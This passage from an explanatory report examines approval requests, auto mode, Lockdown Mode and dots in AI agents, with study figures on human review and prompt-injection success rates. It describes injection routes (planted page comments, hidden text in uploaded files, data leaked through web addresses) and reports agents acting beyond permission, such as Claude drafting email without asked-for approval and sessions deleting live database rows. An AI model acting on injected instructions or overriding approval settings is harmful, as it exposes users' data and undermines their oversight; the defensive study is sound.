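| A request would pass on information from the conversation | ChatGPT, including Atlas and Deep Research | See the information and confirm, unless ChatGPT blocks the request |
| The next site deals with banking or personal medical information | Chrome's agent | Allow or refuse the visit |
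| A site needs a saved password | Chrome's agent | Allow or refuse the sign-in |
| A purchase, payment or message is next | Chrome's agent | Give permission or complete the step personally |
| The agent is about to submit a form, send an email, buy something or type sensitive information | Magentic-UI | Approve or refuse |
| A site asks the agent to accept terms of service | Operator and Claude Computer Use | Confirm or stop |
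| A site asks for a new account or the user's location | Operator | Confirm or stop |

These triggers differ in reliability. Chrome checks sites against a fixed list of sensitive ones, so it should ask every time the agent is about to open a listed bank's site. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and that Google is still improving its accuracy in unclear cases.

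Broad rules about when to ask for approval cause unnecessary requests. Read literally, Magentic-UI's instructions would require the agent to get approval before submitting a hotel's date-search form, even though the traveller asked it to look for rooms on those dates.

Some confirmations hand the task back to the user. In Parker's example, Chrome's agent finds T-shirts, adds them to a basket and leaves the payment to the shopper. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar choice in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a developer can either ask for simple approval or return control so that a person can correct the details. Returning control takes more of the user's time, but people are less likely to carelessly pay for the wrong thing if they have to press the pay button on the shop's own page.

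Commercial agents also have gaps in their permission controls. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five of these agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve such actions in advance. They found no way to approve or refuse any action in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser. In that mode, the agent opened Gmail without asking, although the chat mode needed permission to do so.

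The Claude app had a setting called "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes decided for itself that the user had already consented. For example, it created an email draft without asking. A draft does little harm, and asking about it would probably have annoyed the user. However, a user who chooses that setting expects to be asked, and the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked".

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, goes to the other extreme and recommends requiring approval for every operation with a connected tool, including reads. An agent planning the Lisbon trip would then have to ask each time it checked the calendar or searched the user's email. That may suit a developer testing an unfamiliar tool, but most users would soon stop reading the requests.

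### What a useful request shows

In a warning titled "Check this link is safe", OpenAI shows the user the link's address and explains that it has not verified the link and that the address may share information from the conversation with another site. If something looks wrong, OpenAI advises the user not to open the link and to ask ChatGPT for another source or a summary instead.

The warning describes a specific danger, which is better than a general reminder to be careful, but users still have to find their own data in what may be a long and cluttered web address. ChatGPT's other form of request is easier to judge because it shows the information that would be sent. A traveller searching for a hotel can quickly approve a request that shows two dates and the number of guests, but has a clear reason to stop if it includes a passport number.

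A confirmation request written by the agent can also mislead the user, because a hostile page may have influenced the agent. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser that fills in the request from the action it is about to carry out. The paper reports that attack success fell to 0% on every model tested, with a simulated person making the decisions.

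Accurate details in an approval request do little to help a user who doesn't understand them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command can look routine but run a script that does almost anything.

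*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, suggests that when an agent asks the user about an action, it should also say whether the user can undo it. For a hotel booking, "free cancellation until 12 May" would help more than a technical description of the form.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much such details help when an action looks harmless until one knows what came before. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

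Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests about email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four designs, so every figure in the table comes from 20 people.

| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
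| The exact details of the action as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The sentence stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, that sentence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

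The better requests took twice as long to answer as those with the short description, and the volunteers rated the work as much more demanding. Someone who behaved like the volunteers and answered 20 of the better requests in a day would spend about 11 minutes on them and still approve about a quarter of the forbidden actions. The volunteers may have been unusually alert, because half of their requests were for forbidden actions, a far higher share than in ordinary use.

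The software also has to detect a consequence before it can display it, and a person reading a request cannot make up for a missing warning. In a separate test without volunteers, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

### How often people approve

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. In August it put the figure at 97%. It has not said whether it measured both the same way, so the rise may not reflect a change in behavior.

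A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because if 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe and routine, but thinks such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. This is evidence that people read the plans, but weaker evidence that they catch dangers in them, because a programmer may reject a plan just for choosing a clumsy method. Still, a plan arrives before the work starts and describes the whole task in ordinary language, while a request to run one command arrives in the middle of other work and may mean little by itself.

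Many users had also set Claude Code to ask them less often. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written at least one rule allowing some commands to run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some rules allowed any command, and others allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost equivalent. 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

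Letting an agent act without asking is convenient, but it can hurt users when something goes wrong. Of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved a user who had allowed this. Requiring approval would sometimes have meant hundreds of requests in a session.

A product that learns from past approvals could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may come from fatigue, habit or a deadline, and that developers should not treat it as a wish for the agent to decide alone in future. A traveller who has clicked "allow" 30 times while comparing hotels has not necessarily agreed to let the agent choose one and pay for it.

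### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people catch dangerous actions. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured.

Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

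The testers caught 143 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode caught 937, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping every command that either the tester refused or auto mode blocked would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that were hard for auto mode to catch seem to have been hard for people too.

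Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They caught about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare people who saw it early with people who saw it late. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the difference.

The number of earlier requests cannot explain most of the misses, however, because testers who had seen few requests still approved about five dangerous commands out of six. Asking less often might restore some attention, but people also need requests they can understand and a reason to care about the answer.

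The testers had little reason to care, because they were working on someone else's practice project and would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. A programmer might check a command more carefully if it could erase a month of their own work.

The choice of commands may also have favoured auto mode. Anthropic used clearly dangerous ones, and auto mode did much worse on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues tested. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result while announcing that the product would become the default. These problems don't make the gap of 75 percentage points likely to disappear, but they make the exact figures poor estimates for other settings.

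Browsing is one such setting, because most people would find a request to pay €300 to a named hotel much easier to judge than a line of code. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt the value of routinely asking users to approve technical commands, but weaker reason to stop asking them to confirm payments.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model then scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

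Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, meant harm rated at least seven on a ten-point scale. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures come from real work that had consequences for users. But they are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily than other harmless sessions, auto mode would look safer than it was.

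Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review important changes to live systems by hand, and those who do so add their riskiest work to the manual group. The comparison is therefore consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it cannot show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

### Studies of browsing and everyday errands

Independent studies of confirmations in browser agents are small. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people did some web tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing others. Each site contained a dark pattern, a design that pushes visitors towards a choice they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Participants could pause the recording, signal approval by letting it continue, or signal disagreement by skipping it.

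When Operator asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action. At other times they mostly accepted what it did unless they noticed something unexpected. This is encouraging for purchase confirmations, although people in an hour-long study are probably more attentive than people who use an agent every day.

Supervising the agent had mixed effects. In ten of the 16 tasks, participants avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising than when working alone. They avoided it equally often in four tasks and less often in two. The improvement was especially large for the ticked box, which 80% avoided while supervising and 33.3% avoided alone. But participants concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and became less aware of the manipulation around it. Some of the improvement came from stopping the task early, which protects the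 user but leaves the task unfinished.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as posting publicly about the trip or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

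One group approved or refused every action. On average, its members stopped 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They did far better than the testers in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were very different. Yan described each action in plain language and included the recipient, data or amount. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, and nobody had to answer more than 18 requests.

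Approval also depended heavily on the action. In this group, 88.2% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 20.6% let it post publicly about the trip. Many people may have been glad of the unrequested call, so not every approval of an action they hadn't asked for was a mistake.

In another group, a model let eight routine actions through and asked people about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group stopped 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly fewer than the group that decided on all 18 actions. Cutting the number of requests almost in half did not make people stricter. A day of 18 requests may be too short for fatigue to matter.

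People in the last group set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, but when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. Overall, this group stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

Participants in all three groups nevertheless reported a strong sense of control. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when the action may look helpful, so it is less cautious than it feels. Yan's simulation used no real money or accounts and covered a single scripted day, so people might guard their own bank transactions more carefully.

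Warnings can increase users' trust in a compromised agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. Of those shown a fixed disclaimer, 2.7% noticed a risk, compared with 17.2% of those shown alerts that interrupted the task. Among people who noticed nothing, reminders and alerts often increased trust, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

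The alerts worked best when people could check the problem quickly. Half of the participants who received them noticed something wrong in a web-search task, compared with 15% in both trip planning and email. Checking an itinerary means comparing dates, prices and places, and few people will do that in response to a general warning. A request that pointed out a changed date would give them much less to check.

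### Auto mode becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for customers who had chosen another default. Enterprise customers and developers using Anthropic's models directly had to turn it on at first. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the built-in default on every plan since version 2.1.283 for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code.

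On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. The change brings auto mode to people who use Claude for documents and messages rather than code. Anthropic notes that its published data covers only Claude Code, so there is less evidence for the wider change.

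Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three proposed code changes by morning. Under the old default, the agent would probably have stopped at its first permission request and waited until morning for an answer.

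Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The customers in Vorwerck's article make similar exceptions. The Nuro engineer checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

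Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their satisfaction is weak evidence. Their exceptions are more informative, because even these customers, who dislike permission requests, still want a few of them.

### Which requests seem worth keeping

Each request uses some of the user's attention, so asking about everything is risky as well as slow. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that a system that asks more often can be less safe than one that asks selectively. This is a calculation, not an experiment with people, but it is consistent with the fall in Anthropic's long sessions. According to the Singapore Consensus, Anthropic and the search company Perplexity call approval fatigue a core weakness, and Microsoft wants agents to ask a person only about high-impact or uncertain actions.

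*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) objects more broadly that developers usually judge agents by speed and accuracy, and treat human oversight as something separate. Meanwhile, users must pursue their own goal, check the agent's choices and foresee the consequences of each step. Asking them less often helps only if the remaining requests are easier to answer.

Asking the user to confirm is easiest to justify before a payment, because the user knows what they meant to buy, the amount is easy to check, and a mistake can be expensive. The request should list the items and the total. If it only said "Complete your grocery order?", the user would not see that a planted comment had led the agent to add a bottle of wine to the basket. The agent should also ask before sending a message to another person, and show the recipient, the text and any attachment. It can write the draft without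 asking, since the user will read it before it goes out.

Permanent deletion belongs in the same category. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an option to undo them afterwards. Either would let the agent continue if the user is busy.

Requests for permission to share private information are worth keeping when they show the user what will be sent and where. By that standard, ChatGPT's display of the data about to be sent is better than its warning about an unverified link. The warning can still help, because people may notice something odd in the address, but it is hard to defend when the page is harmless and OpenAI's crawler hasn't found it yet.

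The value of asking a user to confirm a sign-in or a visit to a sensitive site depends on the task. Asking before opening a bank's site adds almost no protection if the user wants to know whether a refund has reached their account, but it could prevent serious harm if the user only asked for a recipe. Products could therefore skip the confirmation when the user has named the site, and ask once when a task unexpectedly needs an account.

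Asking the user to approve a plan at the start also seems worthwhile, since it replaces many smaller requests and people appear to read plans. For long tasks, a few later checks can also save time, for example by letting a traveller correct the wrong weekend before the agent compares 20 hotels. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming work at intermediate points took less time overall than checking everything at the end, especially when the agent had made an early mistake. In the same study, 77% of participants disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

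Requests to approve individual searches, page visits and reads seem the best ones to remove, but only if there are limits on the addresses, sites and accounts the agent can use. These requests are numerous, people can rarely tell a dangerous one from a harmless one, and the limits can provide more of the protection.

On the Lisbon trip, the user might then see four requests: one each for the plan, signing in to the travel account, sending the passport details and the payment. The payment request should state that the rate is non-refundable, since the user may have no other chance to notice before paying.

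## Choosing defaults and offering stricter settings

A developer has to pick one default for all users, but can also offer stricter or looser settings. Four requests for approval may be about right when an agent books a weekend in Lisbon. They would be too many for someone who only wants a table for two on Friday, and too few for an executive whose agent can open the files on an unannounced takeover.

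Anthropic splits the risk of using an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The damage can vary widely between tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent leaks data once in a million tasks. If leaking a dinner booking costs the diner €50, the average loss is a two-hundredth of a cent per task, and preventing it isn't worth even a second of the diner's time. If leaking an executive's takeover plan costs €50 million, the average loss is €50 per task, and preventing it is worth a lot of inconvenience. The executive's agent is probably also more likely to leak, because attackers have more reason to target it.

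The possible damage also changes over time. In May 2026 Anthropic said it routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It would have rejected that level of access a year earlier, but its developers are more productive with it. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but a more capable agent can do more harm when it fails. A default that suited last year's agent may therefore need to be reviewed.

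People turn off protections that get in their way, as many Claude Code users did with permission checks, so a default strict enough for the executive would not solve the problem.

OpenAI has released both Lockdown Mode, which removes much of ChatGPT's access to the web and other services, and dots, which can do more than ordinary ChatGPT and look for work without being asked.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

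OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode is intended for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people do not need it. In June OpenAI began offering the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

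With the June rollout, OpenAI also began recommending the mode whenever a user would accept fewer features for stricter protection. Recommending it by situation is better than recommending it by type of user, because executives also do low-risk tasks such as booking dinner, and someone who is an unlikely target may still want to discuss a medical report in private.

The mode turns off Deep Research and agent mode. ChatGPT can no longer download files to analyse, and code in Canvas cannot reach the network even with the user's approval. Users can still upload documents and pictures, and ChatGPT can still generate images.

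ChatGPT can also still browse, but it reads only cached (stored) copies of web pages. OpenAI says that reading these copies sends no live request outside the network it controls. Even if a planted instruction caused ChatGPT to put private data in a web address, the attacker's site would not receive it.

This is stricter than the index check, because the operator of a site that receives no requests cannot even learn which public pages the agent chose to open.

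The drawback is that stored copies go out of date. OpenAI warns that search results may be stale, limited or unavailable. During the Lisbon rail strike, ChatGPT might find last month's timetable but not the one published an hour ago. It could describe a restaurant from a stored copy of its menu, but not check whether a table is free on Friday.

OpenAI says it disabled some features entirely because it could not give strong guarantees for them based on fixed rules. That is probably why browsing is still available in a reduced form while agent mode is disabled. A stored copy of a page is enough for reading, but an agent that books a table has to use the live site.

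Connected apps also lose many of their functions in Lockdown Mode. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, ChatGPT on personal accounts can still use data it has synced from an app, but it cannot query the app live or change anything in it. ChatGPT's personal finance and shopping features therefore do not work in this mode. The Next Web adds that turning on Lockdown Mode disables Developer Mode, and vice versa.

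The Next Web concludes that ChatGPT's agent and research features lose most of their usefulness in the stricter mode, but that the loss is worthwhile for anyone who handles sensitive data. That seems too broad, because an accountant who uses ChatGPT to update clients' records handles sensitive data and could not do that work in this mode. Limits on which apps and sites the agent can reach would suit the accountant better.

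### What Lockdown Mode leaves open

Hostile instructions can still reach ChatGPT through a cached page or an uploaded file. If the executive uploads a supplier's proposal that contains hidden text, ChatGPT may produce a misleading summary. No data would leak, but the executive might sign a bad contract.

OpenAI does not promise that data can never leak either, and says risk may remain through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that researchers had bypassed Lockdown Mode and gained access to a full chat history, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw. Fixed rules are reliable only for the routes they cover, so outside testing matters as much for a strict mode as for an ordinary one.

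Lockdown Mode does not change network access in Codex. An engineer could turn it on in ChatGPT and still have a programming agent that can reach both the internet and the company's source code. Codex blocks network access by default, so this mainly affects people who have allowed it. They are also the people most likely to assume that Lockdown Mode covers Codex.

Personal users can turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat and leave it on for the rest. An executive can then book dinner in one chat without exposing takeover files in another. This seems a good design, since many people would otherwise leave the mode off. However, Lockdown Mode does not change ChatGPT's memory, which can carry details from one chat into another, so anyone who makes such exceptions should restrict memory as well.

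Companies can decide for their employees whether to use Lockdown Mode. Administrators assign it through a role, and its restrictions apply even if another of the employee's roles allows the restricted feature. To lift them, a workspace owner has to remove the employee from the role. This prevents employees from making a hurried exception before a deadline, but it may also push them towards tools the company doesn't supervise, a risk OpenAI has pointed out.

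OpenAI's announcement and help page do not include figures on how many people use Lockdown Mode or how often they turn it off for a chat. If people often turn it off, that would suggest the mode blocks too much ordinary work.

### Elevated Risk labels

People who leave Lockdown Mode off still have to decide which individual features to use. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a few features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. OpenAI says that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, and that users should be able to decide whether to accept those risks.

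One label appears on the screen where developers turn on internet access for Codex. The screen describes what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. Developers can also use it to restrict Codex to certain sites and types of request. A programmer who wants Codex to look up documentation can allow only the documentation sites and loses little usefulness.

A label does not block anything, and Li and colleagues' test of a fixed disclaimer gives little reason to expect general warnings to help much. The Codex label has a better chance of working because developers see it while choosing a setting, with a safer option on the same screen. It will be much less effective for someone who turned the feature on months ago.

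OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that better safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. It may also label other features. The list of labelled features is worth keeping short, because people would soon ignore a label that appeared on everything.

### How OpenAI ranks app actions

In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every app, so administrators have to choose which apps its users keep. OpenAI advises administrators to consider each action separately and ranks the actions by their risk of data exfiltration.

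| Action | OpenAI's rating | Advice or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing anything in an untrusted app | High | Enable only trusted apps |
| Changing something in a trusted app when outsiders might see the result | High | Avoid unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker would not see it |
| Changing something in a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Medium | Riskier than reading, because it has side effects |
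| Reading from a trusted app | Medium | Changes nothing, but may supply data that an attacker wants |
| Searching an index that an administrator manages | Medium | Avoids some outgoing requests, but can still expose sensitive information |

For trusted apps, an action's risk rating depends on who can see the result, however minor the action looks. Commenting on a document is high risk if people outside the company might be able to open it. Moving a meeting in a calendar that only the executive and an assistant can see is medium risk, even though it could cause more trouble that day.

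None of the actions gets a low rating. Even reading, which changes nothing, gives the agent information that could leak through another feature.

Administrators often won't know who can open a particular document, so if they follow OpenAI's advice strictly, they will keep ChatGPT from making many harmless changes. Employees will then have to copy its text into the documents themselves.

### Dots and their protections

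In *Introducing dots*, OpenAI describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything". It launched them on 29 September 2026 and opened them to more subscribers on 2 December. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, explains that a user gives a dot a goal and the dot works towards it without directions at every step. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and users can reach them through Slack and Microsoft Teams as well as ChatGPT.

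The owner of a dot, OpenAI's AI agent, can open its cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing. Each dot also has its own browser, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). This setup separates the dot from the files and signed-in websites on the owner's machine, with almost no loss of usefulness. The owner can also let a dot work directly on their laptop, but this removes much of that separation.

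OpenAI lists a separate computer and secure sign-ins among its protections, but neither can stop a dot from misusing an account once it has signed in.

Dots also look for ways to help when nobody has given them a task, which OpenAI calls proactive research. During this time they can read the owner's connected apps but cannot send messages or change anything in them. The restriction makes sense because, without a request, a reviewer has no clear way to judge whether an action such as sending an invoice fits what the user wanted. Read-only access still has some risk, since OpenAI ranks reading from a trusted app as medium risk.

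Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. The tester's dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. This approval step interfered less with what the tester wanted than most safeguards do, because the dot still did nearly all the work and left only one short document to check.

A dot must pass a check called auto-review before it takes an action that could affect its owner's accounts or share information. A separate monitoring system can pause or stop the dot if it detects a safety concern. OpenAI also calls Codex's reviewer auto-review, but that reviewer's test results may not apply to dots, because judging an email to a client is different from judging a programmer's command.

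Users can also set Custom Rules, which OpenAI describes as a way to set their preferences for how dots take action. Yan's experiment suggests some caution about rules that only make a dot ask first. If users never want a dot to post publicly or spend money, a rule that forbids it should protect them better than one that makes the dot ask each time.

Riley reports that OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes". This advice is sound but hard to follow, since much of the appeal of an always-on agent is not having to watch it.

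### Meta's Muse

Meta released a rival personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. According to Riley, it also runs on a dedicated cloud computer, and most of what people use it for is free. Many of its users will therefore have no administrator to choose settings for them, so the defaults are especially important.

Meta's Rule of Two requires human supervision or another reliable check for a personal agent that reads strangers' web pages and can act in private accounts. This requirement still applies if the agent runs on a separate computer. A dot can no longer make changes in its owner's apps during proactive research, which brings it closer to satisfying the rule.

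### What each setting allows

The table compares ordinary ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode and dots.

| Ability | Ordinary ChatGPT | Lockdown Mode | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | Live pages, with checks on unverified addresses | Stored copies only | Live pages, in the dot's own browser |
| Long research tasks | Deep Research | Deep Research is off | Yes, including research nobody requested |
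| Acting on websites | Agent mode | Agent mode is off | Yes, with auto-review of risky actions |
| Reading connected apps | Yes | Synced data on personal accounts; the administrator's choice in managed workspaces | Yes |
| Changing things in apps | Yes, with some confirmations | Largely blocked on personal accounts; the administrator's choice in managed workspaces | Yes, after auto-review and, for sensitive actions, the user's approval; not during proactive research |
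| Working with files | Files the user uploads or ChatGPT downloads | Uploaded files only | Files on the dot's computer and, with permission, on the user's laptop |

Ordinary ChatGPT is enough for booking the dinner. With Lockdown Mode on, the diner would have to check for free tables and make the booking themselves, and the mode would protect little more than a name and a time. A dot could also book the table, but one meal doesn't require connecting several accounts to an always-on agent.

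A strict setting limits a user least when they already have the material the task needs, so the executive loses less in Lockdown Mode than the table might suggest. ChatGPT can still summarise the takeover files, compare two drafts of an agreement and look for inconsistencies, because these tasks use uploaded documents. It cannot find this morning's share price, but the executive can look that up in seconds.

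OpenAI does not mention dots in its help page for Lockdown Mode, so it is unclear whether the mode restricts them. Until OpenAI clarifies this, the executive should keep confidential accounts disconnected from any dot.

### How much to leave to the user

The Next Web calls Lockdown Mode a "pragmatic concession" because OpenAI accepts that prompt injection will persist and lets users give up features to reduce their exposure. Users then have to decide whether they need the mode, whether to accept a feature labelled as risky, which Custom Rules to write and which of a dot's results to check. Willison worried that CaMeL's policies would place a similar burden on users.

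There is a good argument for leaving some of these choices to users. They can tell more easily than OpenAI whether a spreadsheet describes a takeover or a football league. They know much less about how often attacks succeed or how data might leave the product, and a label or settings page does not change that. It therefore seems fair to ask users how sensitive their work is, but not to make them figure out which features are dangerous. Lockdown Mode mostly meets this standard because one switch changes many features at once. Its main failing is the exception for Codex, which users have to know about in advance.

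A looser setting can require a lot of expert work, as OpenAI's use of its own agents shows. OpenAI runs its persistent internal agents with sandboxing, auto-review, detailed monitoring, a separate identity for each agent, and trusted services that control the agents. *Running Codex safely* describes related controls for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's secure storage and works only through OpenAI's own ChatGPT workspace, so its activity appears in the company's logs. OpenAI also writes rules so that Codex treats some commands as safer than others.

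Other companies can get some of this help with specialist dots, which OpenAI is testing. An employer gives each dot its own identity and credentials for a single job, such as processing invoices, and OpenAI's engineers help the first customers define what each dot is responsible for. An invoice dot with no access to the executive's email cannot leak it, and doesn't need that access to do its work. People who set up a personal dot at home have to set such limits themselves, most simply by connecting only the accounts that the current job needs.

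## Measuring protection and its cost

Someone choosing between an agent's ordinary setting and a stricter one would want to know how often attacks succeed under each, and how much of the user's work still gets done. Developers publish more about attacks than about lost usefulness. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their goal. A low rate may mean the agent is well protected or the attacks were weak.

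### What the rate counts

A single test of one model can produce very different attack success rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with that model in July, includes browser results for the older Opus 4.8. The attacker had ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. When the model worked without safeguards and reasoned at length before acting, 31.5% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 81 environments (63%). With auto mode on, one of the 1,290 attempts succeeded (0.08%).

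All three figures are correct. The 31.5% is the estimated chance that a single attack of this kind works on the model without safeguards, and the 63% is the share of situations that a persistent attacker could exploit. The 0.08% is closest to the risk that a user of the protected product would face. A news story that quotes only one of these figures tells readers very little unless it also says what was counted and which safeguards were in place.

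The risk in an ordinary task depends on how often an agent encounters an attack, as well as on these rates. Suppose that one page in 100,000 contains an attack, that planning the Lisbon trip takes 50 pages, and that 2% of attacks succeed. Then an attack would succeed on about one trip in 100,000. The figure of one page in 100,000 is invented, but it affects the risk as much as the success rate that developers measure.

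### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 0.2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is about 3%.

The security firm Gray Swan tested Opus 5 using a benchmark it built with Britain's AI Security Institute, a similar American government centre and several AI developers. A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases. The simple calculation from the single-attempt rate gives about 3%, which overstates the risk by about half. The gap is wider for more vulnerable models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an older Gray Swan test, and VentureBeat gives results for Opus 4.6 working through a graphical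 interface.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts, as measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| Opus 4.8, same test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

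The measured figures are lower than independent attempts would produce because attacks succeed more often in some scenarios than in others. In an extreme case, an agent might fail every time in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest. The chance of at least one successful attack would then be 2% whether the attacker made one attempt or 15. Real agents are somewhere between this and full independence. A single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have produced at least one success 98% of the time, yet roughly a fifth of the attacks were still failing after 200 attempts.

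Clustering helps developers, because fixing a few weak scenarios can remove most of the successful attacks. It is less reassuring for users, because an attacker who can plant reviews on hundreds of hotel pages gets many attempts with little effort, and the success rate for a single attempt understates what that attacker can achieve.

### Fixed attacks and stronger attackers

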